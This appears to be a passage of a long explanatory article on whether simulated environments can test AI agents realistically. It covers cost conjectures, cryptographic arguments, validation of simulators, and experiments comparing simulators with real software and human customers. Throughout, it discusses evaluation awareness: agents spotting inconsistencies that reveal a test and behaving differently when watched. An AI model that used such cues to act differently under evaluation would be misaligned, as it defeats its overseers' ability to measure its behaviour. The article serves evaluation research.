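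For example, a chess-playing robot with a camera sees the whole room, but a program can play just as well from a list of moves. Recommending a good move still requires some information about the position. The amount of information needed also depends on how accurate the result must be. Calculating a project's exact cost requires every individual amount, but if an error of $1,000 is acceptable, rounded amounts could be enough.

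A test has to supply at least the minimum information the task requires. This is easy for holiday recommendations, where the evaluator can invent a traveller who likes hiking and leave out other details, but a tax return needs every invoice. Kovařík argues that for some situations, such as a conflict between the United States and China, nobody has all the information needed to build a convincing test.

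The facts in a test also have to agree with each other. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* gives the example of an invented war, which would require the evaluator to make consistent changes to share prices, flight routes, cancelled events and the news. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of facts, since 100 facts form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 facts form 499,500. The cost of a test that nobody could distinguish from reality may therefore rise faster than the complexity of the task. *The Argument* describes this as an asymmetry, because the evaluator has to get every detail right while a single mistake can show that the scenario is invented.

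Counting pairs of facts overstates the work of keeping them consistent when many of the facts come from one source. Accounting software can produce a thousand figures from a single ledger, and they will agree without anyone checking half a million pairs. The evaluator can also copy real records, which mostly agree with each other already. Consistency takes a lot of work mainly when no program or record connects the facts, as with a war's effects on a particular supplier's prices, deliveries and mood.

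Kovařík and his co-authors do not claim to have proved the conjecture. In *Open Problems*, they describe the theorem they would like to have. If E is a task's minimum entanglement and C is the cost of a test that a judge can distinguish from reality with advantage at most ε, it would state that

C ≥ f(E),

where f is superpolynomial, meaning that it eventually grows faster than E², E³ or any other fixed power of E. (The ε here is a limit on the judge's success over the whole test, not the per-step error from earlier.)

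They have run into three obstacles:

1. They have no satisfactory definition of minimum entanglement. They tried using the mutual information between the task's solution and the state of the environment, but found their definitions either too loose or too dependent on one particular formalism.
2. They need to decide what makes a test indistinguishable. The judge might see one response or hold a long interaction in which each question depends on the previous answers, and its computing power might be limited or not.
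3. Even with good definitions, they have not found a way to prove that consistent scenarios are hard to generate.

They would also welcome a counterexample, such as an efficient method for building indistinguishable tests for a broad class of highly entangled tasks. To get some evidence without a proof, they have designed, but not yet built, an experiment that tries to present the internet as it might look a week from now. It would cover four settings in order of increasing difficulty: a single code repository, a set of approved websites, a company's internal systems, and the full internet. They predict that the last two will be far harder to imitate than the first two.

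Even if the conjecture were proved, simulated tests could still be useful. The conjecture matters most for measuring tendencies, because a test of ability can often still work when the agent knows it is being tested.

### What computational theory shows

Cryptography offers an example of a weak simulator whose output powerful judges can't tell from the real thing. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a long string that looks like a series of coin tosses. Cryptographers usually assume, though nobody has proved, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). If they do, it is possible to build generators whose output no efficient judge can reliably distinguish from real coin tosses, even if the judge uses far more computing power than the generator. An ordinary laptop can run such a generator, and nobody knows how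 to detect its output, even with all the computers in the world.

Pseudorandom generators also show that total variation distance can exaggerate a simulator's error. A generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit strings. The distance between its output and real coin tosses is therefore almost 1, so the error bound from the coupling argument is useless. But suppose an agent receives one of these strings and an automatic check scores its work. If the agent and the check both run efficiently, together they are an efficient judge. A substantial difference between the agent's success rates on generated and real strings would distinguish the two, which is supposed to be impossible for an efficient judge. The measured success rate must therefore be almost exactly right, even if the agent has much more computing power than the simulator.

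Other environments cannot be simulated even by a simulator about as capable as the agent. Suppose a task involves a payment confirmation that a real bank has digitally signed. Anyone can check the signature in milliseconds, but only someone with the bank's secret key can feasibly produce it. A very simple agent could use the confirmation, while a far more capable simulator could not generate it. The same is true of the solution to a hard mathematical puzzle, such as the unsolved code-breaking problem mentioned earlier.

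An evaluator can sometimes create a puzzle and its solution together, which avoids having to solve it. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard, so an evaluator who starts with the primes already has the answer. Kovařík and his co-authors see such planted solutions as a possible route to refuting their conjecture, but planting can sometimes be detected. In a network of a million people where a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected, someone could secretly connect 100 people to each other, and no known efficient method could reliably find the group. If they connected 10,000, the members would have noticeably more connections than everyone else. Nobody knows whether a planted merger offer, with its effects on prices, contracts and news, would be hard to detect, like the small group, or easy, like the large one.

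Coin tosses are also unusual because the evaluator knows exactly what they should look like. Imitating an unfamiliar source is more expensive with known general methods. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) constructs a simulator for ℓ bits of unknown information that may depend on some visible input. To keep every judge of size s from gaining an advantage above ε, the simulator needs a size of order

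s · 2^(5ℓ) / ε².

For a single bit and an advantage of 1%, this is 320,000 times the size of the judge, ignoring constant factors. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) proves a lower bound for simulators that query the judges without looking inside them, and only on the current input. They must make on the order of ℓ/ε² queries, or about 10,000 in the same example. All the relevant algorithms published at the time worked this way. These results resemble the recursion problem, since the simulator needs more computation than the judge it has to fool. But the lower bound applies only to such simulators, and one that uses known structure in the environment may need much less.

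*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for language models. It proves that training a model to predict the next token can produce text that no recurrent neural network of limited size can distinguish from the training data over a window of k tokens. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. Training on one token at a time can therefore produce realistic longer passages. However, the comparison is with text like the training data, so the theorem gives no guarantee when a new agent takes the simulation into situations unlike that data.

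Computational theory therefore does not settle the dispute. A simulator can be much weaker than the agent in some environments but would have to be much stronger in others, so evaluators still have to find out which kind of environment they have.

### The regress of validation

A simple way to check a simulator is to have another model look for unrealistic responses. Anthropic used a classifier to assess realism in Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated scenarios. It ran the scenarios on 10 models, with two others as auditors, and had three models judge the transcripts. The classifier and a set of rewritten scenarios both reduced how often the tested models showed signs of evaluation awareness.

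A model used to check a simulator can miss flaws that match its own errors. If it wrongly predicts that suppliers always forgive late payments, it will approve a simulated supplier who does so. The evaluator could add a second model to check the first, but the second may make the same error, as may any model added after it. Adding checkers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Three checkers that each miss 10% of a simulator's flaws will all miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they learned from similar text and miss the same flaws.

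Agreement between simulators does not show that either is correct. Ding and Wang distinguish consistency from correctness, since an environment that returns the same wrong response every time is still consistent. Two simulators in *OccuBench* agreed on 24 out of 28 comparisons, but both could be wrong about how a hospital works. Ding and Wang argue that correctness requires an independent channel to the real world that shows, for example, whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived.

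The chain of checks therefore has to end in real observations, though these need not cover the whole task. For example, an evaluator can compare a simulated supplier's replies with a few hundred real ones without running a firm for a year. But a close match is evidence that the simulator is accurate only for situations similar to those in the sample.

### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Some of the real observations an evaluator would need are too dangerous to collect. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that all evaluation assumes a system's behaviour in tests is informative about its effects in deployment. But a test has to be harmless, whereas a useful deployed agent usually has some power to do harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the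 safe-to-dangerous shift.

An agent in a test might transfer a firm's payroll to the wrong account. In a harmless test, no money moves and no employee misses a rent payment, so the simulator has to make up the angry calls and the bank's investigation. An evaluator can check these responses against records of past payroll errors. But to check them for this agent's own mistakes, someone would have to give it access to real money, and the test was supposed to help decide whether to do that. The evaluator therefore cannot fully validate the test's realism before release.

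*Bounding eval awareness* proposes a partial solution that uses trusted people in place of the untested model. A team of experts, with help from AI tools, would work in copies of the test environments and in real ones with internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. They would then try to tell which was which. The researchers could also train a classifier on transcripts of the team's work. If neither the team nor the classifier could find a difference, this would be some evidence that a model with roughly expert ability couldn't either.

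The proposal depends on the team being at least as good as the model at finding differences. Its proponents acknowledge that this is uncertain, since language models can infer a surprising amount from small samples of text. The method is also expensive, and they do not expect it to work for models well above human level. Using transcripts from a weaker model already in use is cheaper, but provides weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

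### How far the replies go

A commenter on *If This Were a Test* suggested that evaluators could run realistic tests with fewer resources by generating the environment on demand. If a firm has 10,000 files and the agent opens 60, the simulator only has to write those 60. If a contradiction appears, the evaluator can restore an earlier point in the test and generate a better response. Kovařík replied that this is possible in principle but would take a lot of work in complex situations, because some contradictions would involve things from much earlier in the test and it would not always be clear what had gone wrong. Eventually, building parts of the environment in full might take less work.

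The cost depends mostly on how far back the evaluator has to go. Suppose 1% of simulated responses contradict something earlier. If the evaluator notices each contradiction immediately and replaces only the faulty response, a 1,000-step rollout takes about 1,010 responses. If every contradiction forces a restart from the beginning, the expected number is

(0.99^(−1000) − 1) / 0.01,

or about 2.3 million. Most real tests would fall somewhere between these extremes, and keeping contracts and stock levels in a database would push them towards the cheap end.

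Rolling back can also bias the results. An agent that compares every invoice with the original contract will uncover more contradictions than a careless one. If the evaluator throws away the affected rollouts, careful behaviour will be under-represented in the rest. Repairing the response and letting the agent continue reduces this bias, but if the agent has already acted on the faulty information, the evaluator has to rerun those actions too. Rollback also doesn't fix responses that are consistent but wrong.

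Another option is to limit what the agent sees in both testing and deployment. If a purchasing agent can deal with suppliers only through an order form, the simulator has to produce prices, quantities and delivery dates, but not conversations. This makes the test more faithful by simplifying the real job. *If This Were a Test* objects that the most important tasks tend to need the most information, so the restrictions could make the agent much less useful.

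Kovařík and his co-authors think the most promising approach is to test agents on tasks the evaluator really has. A researcher can test whether a model gives bad advice on a grant proposal by using one they are actually writing. An AI company can do the same with its own research, whereas an outsider would have to invent the code, the data and the colleagues. The real starting situation provides the detailed facts that simulators otherwise lack.

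This method still requires some staging. If the researcher runs the test after submitting the proposal, they have to remove the confirmation email and any other sign that the deadline has passed. The method is also limited to real situations, so it can't cover a crisis that hasn't happened yet. For a long task, the larger limitation is that only the beginning is real. An evaluator could give an agent a copy of an actual firm's books, contracts and correspondence as they stood on 1 June, but once the agent changes a price on 2 June, the simulator has to produce the rest of the year's events.

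## Experiments that compare language-model simulators with working environments

Researchers sometimes test a language-model simulator by having it imitate software that already runs, such as a text game or a shopping site. The software gives the correct response to every action, so researchers can count the simulator's mistakes and see how each one affects the rest of the rollout. Evaluators would gain little from testing agents in such a simulator, because the real software is available.

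The simplest comparison tests the simulator one step at a time. Researchers give it a real rollout up to some action, have it generate the next response, and compare that with what the software returned. Each test starts from a real rollout, so one mistake can't cause another.

To study longer tasks, researchers have the agent do the whole task in the simulator and again in the real environment, then compare the success rates. They can also replay the agent's actions from the simulator in the real environment. For example, if an agent finds and pays an invoice in simulated accounting software, the researchers run the same commands in the same order in the real software, where the payment fails if the simulator invented the invoice. The agent can't react during a replay, so one bad command can cause a rollout to fail even though the agent would have recovered if it had seen the error message.

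All three comparisons require a working environment, which nobody has for the suppliers and rivals of a simulated firm. The results below therefore come from the kinds of environment that are easiest to specify in code.

### Checking single steps

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models simulate single steps, under conditions that favoured the simulator. They ran GPT-4o-mini for up to 30 steps in each of 191 small programs, such as a system for managing mutual funds, and recorded each program's stored data before and after every action. They then selected 400 actions from 167 of the programs. For each action, the language model under test received the stored data, the action, and the code that carries it out, so it didn't have to remember earlier steps or guess the rules. It only had to write the program's reply and list every change to the data.

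The researchers grouped the actions by how many changes each one made. A hundred changed nothing, 50 made one or two changes, 200 made three to six, and 50 made seven to twelve. The overall scores depend on this mix, so they don't show how often a simulator would go wrong in an ordinary rollout.

A reply counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly, and the data had to match exactly after a program applied the model's list of changes. Seven models took the test without extended reasoning:

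| Model | Reply correct | Data correct when nothing should change | Data correct when something should change | Data correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | 100% | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.5% | 100% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.0% | 100% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.0% | 99% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 80.5% | 100% | 21.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 99% | 17.3% | 37.8% |
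| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.5% | 100% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

The 100 actions that changed nothing account for about 25 points of each overall score. Claude and MiniMax have low reply scores partly because of a formatting error: they often left out the structure that the program puts around its messages. Extended reasoning helped little. With it, the models got between 19% and 25% of the real changes right.

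In a larger set with 100 actions for each number of changes, accuracy on the data was 53–81% for one change, 22–39% for two, and 1–6% for five. It rose to 6–24% for seven, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of changes. In the original set, the large updates that models got right were mostly repetitive, such as blocking out ten consecutive days in a booking calendar. Models did worse when one action changed several unrelated things.

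The models often missed side effects. Among failed predictions for actions that should have made three or more changes, including creating a new record such as a log entry for returned equipment, 68–79% left out the record. The models also relied on their own assumptions instead of the code they had been given. In one example, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations made about 12 days apart. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, while Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 wrongly reported that the latitudes were invalid.

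Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved values that no model could have known, such as timestamps the program sets when it runs. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 actions in this range right, or 19%. Counting all its failures that involved unknowable values as correct would raise its score only to about 42%.

For a long test, the most worrying errors are the ones the agent can't see. With four of the models, the reply was exactly right in 50–64% of the failures with three or more changes. An agent could receive a correct confirmation that it had returned a piece of equipment while the simulator's records still showed it as on loan. The agent would discover the mistake only if it looked at those records later, perhaps hundreds of steps on. An error might also never matter, because a missing log entry, for example, is harmless if nobody reads the log. The single-step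 error rate therefore doesn't determine how often a whole simulated task goes wrong.

### Following errors through a whole task

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested whole tasks in four text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a mock shopping site). They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate these environments, using GPT-4o's rollouts in the real ones. The training data had 40,000 rollouts for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop.

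Training made a large difference. With three examples instead of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next response exactly in 77% of cases in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld. The trained Qwen model, which is generally far less capable, reached 99.9% and 98.6%. Its accuracy was 79% in WebShop and 71% in TextWorld, although the TextWorld figure is too low because the game can describe the same situation in several ways.

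To find out how the remaining errors affect a whole task, Li and colleagues used a consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = (success rate when the simulated actions are replayed in the real environment) / (success rate when the agent works in the real environment).

Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks in the real environment. It then attempts the same 100 tasks in the simulator, and 45 of its action sequences succeed when replayed in the real environment. The ratio is 45/50, or 90%. It can exceed 100% if the agent happens to choose better actions in the simulator.

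With the Qwen simulator, the averages over seven agents were:

| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 67% |

Simulator errors distorted success rates here much less than the worst-case theory allows. At SciWorld's error rate of 1.4% per step, the coupling bound allows simulated and real success rates to differ by up to 51 percentage points over 50 steps. The averages differed by about 3 points.

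These averages understate the simulator's errors for individual agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of the real SciWorld tasks but only 46% of the simulated ones, while GPT-4-turbo completed 37% of the real tasks and 50% of the simulated ones. The simulator therefore ranked GPT-4-turbo above Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Claude's success rate in the real environment was 29 points higher. Across the seven agents, simulated and real success rates differed by about 8.5 points on average, but the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

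The consistency ratio does not reveal this, because it does not depend on the success rate inside the simulator. Claude's ratio was 88% and GPT-4-turbo's was 99%. The simulator also decides whether the agent has finished the task. Claude's action sequences succeeded in 58% of replays, so the simulator must have marked some good rollouts as failures. An evaluator who wants to estimate an agent's success rate should look first at the gap between simulated and real success. The ratio mainly shows whether actions that the agent learns or plans in the simulator will work outside it.

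The simulators did worst in WebShop, where search results depend on a product catalogue they had never been given. They made up the results, so the agent shopped for products that didn't exist. When the researchers started the rollouts from real search results, a correction called anchoring, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This improvement suggests that the simulator had mostly lacked facts, since its skill at imitating a shop had not changed.

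The researchers gave the ALFWorld and SciWorld simulators a full description of the initial situation, including what was inside closed cupboards. This is legitimate, because a simulator should have more information than the agent. But while the contents of a kitchen or a shopping catalogue can be written down before the test begins, much of the information needed to simulate a firm, such as a rival's next price, doesn't exist yet and depends partly on what the agent does.

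### Why the weaker agents did worse

In these experiments, small simulators often had lower consistency ratios with the weakest agent than with stronger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger agents needed stronger simulators. With the Qwen simulator, GPT-4o-mini had a consistency ratio of 70% in SciWorld, 71% in TextWorld and 16% in WebShop, while GPT-5 had 89%, 100% and 61%. The WebShop figure for GPT-4o-mini is very uncertain because the agent completed only about a dozen of the 200 real tasks, but the Llama simulator shows a similar pattern.

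Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since GPT-4o-mini's behavior often differed most from the GPT-4o rollouts used to train the simulators. To test this explanation, they trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 rollouts from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 rollouts from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four, but its ratio still rose from 49% to 81%. Both simulators were trained on the same number of rollouts, so the improvement came from the variety of the data.

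More variety didn't help every agent. The average ratio fell from 81% to 79% for the four agents that supplied the data, and from 87% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a fixed number of rollouts, covering more kinds of behaviour leaves fewer examples of each.

These results count against the strict version of the recursion claim, that a simulator must be generally as capable as the agent. In ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model simulated the environment for GPT-5 with a consistency ratio of 95%.

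These results don't count against the moderate version. No one in ALFWorld competes or negotiates with the agent, and a fridge cools a mug in the same way for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o-mini, so a simulator that has learned the rules needs no further skill to produce the responses. The tasks also give a strong agent little room to be inventive, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and GPT-4o had already demonstrated many of them. A strong agent running a firm would have much more room, and could stray from the training data as GPT-4o-mini did here.

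### A mistake that stays hidden

A simulator can make a mistake and then remain perfectly consistent with it. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give an example from ALFWorld. The agent is holding a box of tissues and has to put it somewhere:

1. The agent enters a command beginning with "put". The real game doesn't support this command, so nothing happens and the agent is still holding the box.
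2. A simulator that works from a simple prompt reports that the agent has put the box down.
3. From then on, the simulator treats the box as being in its new place. Every later response agrees with this, and the task ends in success.
4. On replay, the real game ignores the "put" command. The box never leaves the agent's hands, and the task fails.

The researchers also tested Trace2Env, a simulator they built from records of real rollouts. It correctly responded that nothing had happened. When the agent checked what it was carrying, the box was still there, and the help text listed "move" as a valid command. The agent used "move" and completed the task.

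Long and colleagues compared the two simulators on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks:

| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, simple prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 3.2% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 91.4% |
| SciWorld, simple prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 52.9% |
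| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 70.6% |

In both environments, the agent succeeded more often in the simply prompted simulator than in Trace2Env, but fewer of its action sequences from the simply prompted simulator worked on replay. The difference on replay is very large in ALFWorld but only six tasks out of 40 in SciWorld, so the SciWorld estimate is less certain.

Success rates alone would have been misleading in ALFWorld. The simply prompted simulator's estimate was 4 percentage points away from the true rate and Trace2Env's was 5, so the worse simulator looks slightly more accurate. Its estimate was probably close only because this agent was good at the real tasks. A simulator that accepts invalid commands may give almost any agent a high score. GPT-4o-mini completed just 8% of the real ALFWorld tasks in Li and colleagues' experiments, but its success rate could easily have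 been much higher in a simulator this lenient.

Replay reliably shows that the simulator misled the agent, but the 3% doesn't show how many separate mistakes the simulator made. Many ALFWorld chores end with putting an object somewhere, so one misunderstood command could account for many of the failed replays. In the real game, the agent would have seen that "put" did nothing and tried something else, as its 93% success rate suggests.

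### Combining a language model with code

Trace2Env avoids some of these mistakes by dividing the work between a language model and ordinary code. Before the test, a language model reads records of real rollouts and compiles a "worldbook", which contains the available actions, the kinds of fact the simulator must track, rules inferred from the records, and the original examples. For ALFWorld, the researchers used 40 successful rollouts with 836 turns in total.

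During the test, the simulator handles each action as follows:

1. The language model looks up relevant rules and examples in the worldbook, along with the current state and the earlier turns of the task.
2. It proposes a response and a list of changes to the state.
3. A program tries out the changes on a copy of the state and checks them against the worldbook's definitions, rules and constraints.
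4. If the changes pass, the program saves them and the agent receives the response. Otherwise the program rejects them.

The saved state matters when an action has no visible effect. For example, deleting a file in a terminal often produces no output. If the agent tries to open the file 200 steps later, the simulator has to return an error. A model that works only from the transcript has to infer from the old command that the file is gone, whereas a saved state can record this directly.

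The program can reject a change that breaks a known rule, but it can't detect a wrong change that is plausible and permitted. For example, code could confirm that a supplier has the stock, but not that the supplier would have agreed to the price. *EnvSimBench* shows the same limitation. Its program also applied the changes that the model had listed, and the resulting data was usually wrong because the lists were wrong.

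In some website simulators, the language model predicts only what a click changes, and the system then works out the new page from the old one. The model generates less text this way, since a page can run to thousands of tokens while a click alters only a few elements. But the method may suit short tasks best. According to the survey of text world models by Li and colleagues, one group found that describing only the changes worked about as well as predicting whole pages when an agent planned a few steps ahead, but deteriorated fastest as the plans got longer.

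Long and colleagues also tested single-step predictions in seven other environments, including terminals, phones and websites. GPT-5.2 compared each simulated response with the real one and scored it out of 100. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Trace2Env averaged 75.9, against 69.5 for a simple prompt. These scores are weaker evidence than the replays because they depend on another language model's judgement. They also understate the value of tracking state, since each prediction starts from a real history. In the terminal environment, removing the saved state lowered the score by about one point, which is close to the margin of error.

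The extra accuracy is expensive. In that environment, Trace2Env made five model calls for each response, which together cost about 19 cents and took 38 seconds. A simple prompt cost about 4 cents and took 26 seconds. At those rates, the simulator's responses in one 1,000-step rollout with Trace2Env would cost about $190 and take more than ten hours, not including the agent's own time.

Even so, Trace2Env could be more practical than a specially trained simulator, because it needs far less real data. It reached a consistency ratio of 91% in ALFWorld with 40 recorded rollouts, while the trained Qwen simulator reached 96% with 40,000. A company is much more likely to have records of 40 contract negotiations than of 40,000. The two consistency ratios aren't directly comparable, because the agents and test tasks differed.

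### Training on simulated feedback

A simulator can be useful for training agents without being accurate enough to test them. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of some tools and one example rollout at a time, and had them generate new rollouts without running any of the tools. For customer-service tasks, they expanded about 5,000 examples into 90,000 rollouts. They trained other models on these rollouts, and Qwen2.5-32B's average score on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose from 36.9 to 58.9, compared with 54.2 for GPT-4o.

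They also trained a smaller model by trial and error on office tasks, using OpenAI's o4-mini both to simulate the software and to judge whether it had completed each task. On tasks with two applications, the trained model completed 64.7%, compared with 60.8% for a model trained in the real office environment. On tasks with three applications, the figures were 34.5% and 28.6%.

A case study by Li and colleagues offers a likely explanation for why practising with the simulator worked better than practising in the real environment. When an action failed, the real environment returned a short, fixed error message. The simulator explained the problem, for instance by pointing out that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and this helped the agent correct its mistake. Such hints are useful in training but would be an error in a test, because the agent could succeed by using advice that the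 real software doesn't give.

Training gains can therefore come from the features that make a simulator unfaithful. They can also come from general practice, such as learning to call tools in the right format, which doesn't require the simulated results to be true. The gains show that the feedback was good enough to learn from, but a success rate measured inside the simulator could still have an error of any size.

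*From Word to World* contains a similar example. Before paying in WebShop, an agent could use the simulator to predict whether the purchase would complete the task, and keep shopping if it would not. This helped all seven agents, although the simulators were least consistent in WebShop. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to 50, perhaps because repeated checking led the agent into situations where the simulator's predictions were worse.

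### How long the tested tasks were

All of these tasks are short compared with a simulated year. *EnvSimBench* scores one step at a time. *From Word to World* trained its simulators on real rollouts of at most 50 turns. Trace2Env used ALFWorld records that averaged about 21 turns. The office agents trained on simulated feedback had at most 40 rounds of interaction per task.

Good results at these lengths may not hold for longer tasks. If the consistency ratio were 96% for tasks of 20 steps, and 4% of the remaining rollouts went wrong in every further 20 steps, the ratio at 1,000 steps would be 0.96^50, or about 13%. The real decline could be slower if some errors correct themselves, or faster if the simulator loses track of a long history. None of these experiments measured how consistency changes with task length, so they can't show which is the case.

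A proper test of the recursion claim would have to vary simulator strength, agent strength and task length together, and compare the results with a real environment. None of the studies described here does this. *From Word to World* paired seven agents with two simulators, but used simulators of similar size and did not vary task length. Hu and colleagues' *OccuBench* used more varied simulators, but only on short tasks and without a real environment for comparison.

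Such an experiment would be feasible with existing software. Researchers could give an agent 1, 5 or 25 household chores in one ALFWorld home without resetting it between chores. No single chore would become harder for the agent, but the simulator would have to keep track of where everything had been moved. Researchers could repeat the test with several sizes of simulator and several agents, and the real game would supply the correct responses at almost no cost. The results would show how quickly the simulator's errors build up and whether they build up faster with a stronger agent. They would not show how well a simulator can imitate people who reply to the agent.

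## Simulated users, customers and suppliers compared with real ones

To check a simulated customer, researchers have to recruit real people, give them the same task and the same agent, and see whether the results match. They can check a simulated text game by running the real game's code, but there is no such code for a customer.

Replaying recorded conversations isn't enough to test a new agent, because a recorded "yes" may make no sense if the agent asks a different question, as Luo and Gao (2026) point out in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. At Meta, they therefore have a language model play the customer, but only after checking that it sticks to the original customer's task and behaves stably.

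### How τ-bench simulates a customer

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for a fictional online shop and a fictional airline. It is the forerunner of τ²-bench, and has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task works as follows:

1. A language model playing the customer gets written instructions that the agent can't see. For example, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, and will take the most expensive if there are several.
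2. The customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent can look up and change orders in a working database, and it has to follow the company's policies.
3. A program compares the final database with the one correct result, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent succeeds only if both are right.

The database runs real code, so the customer is the only part that needs a language model. Researchers can therefore replace the simulated customer with a person and leave everything else unchanged, as two groups did in 2026.

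### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could thus raise an agent's score almost nine percentage points by changing only the simulated customer. Newer models may have seen the published tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference.

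The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and both sets were split into three age groups. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people. Each person played the customer in four of 18 shop tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

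The researchers chose the 18 tasks by difficulty. They ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%, while the rate with the American participants was 45.2%.

A gap of five points looks small, but it hides larger errors in both directions. To measure them, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

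calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for the American participants was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, or 60%, it managed only 39.0% with people.

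The first difference is partly a statistical effect, because some tasks may have failed all five runs by chance. If the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks with five failures would succeed about 14% of the time on a rerun with the *same* simulated customer. That would explain almost half of the 30.8%. This effect doesn't explain the second difference, because tasks with three successes out of five should still succeed about 57% of the time. However, there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

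The simulator also fitted some groups of people worse than others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India (ages 18–34) | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya (ages 18–34) | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria (ages 18–34) | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not significant. An evaluator who used only the simulated customer would see a single success rate of 50% and could not tell that the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

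Simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each kind of customer and decided who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures and the customer for 40%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24% and the customer for 62%. Simulated customers followed their instructions more closely, so an evaluator who looked only at simulated failures would blame the agent too often and miss its trouble with confused customers.

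But some of that confusion comes from the experiment. The participants played a role from written instructions, and someone who misread them might ask for the wrong product, whereas a real customer knows which product they want. Real customers make other mistakes, such as quoting the wrong order number, but the 62% is probably too high an estimate of how often they would cause a failure.

The obvious remedy is to change the simulator's prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases, the calibration error fell for the Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English groups and rose for the other two. The agent's results changed enough to move 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but chance could explain it equally well, because under the same assumption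 of evenly spread success rates, rerunning the original prompt five times would also move about 11 tasks.

Giving the simulated customer a nationality also had mixed effects. A typical first name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent prompt for Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. There were too few runs to tell how much of either change is real.

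### Scoring a simulator against people

The second study covered more tasks and many more simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 Americans play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

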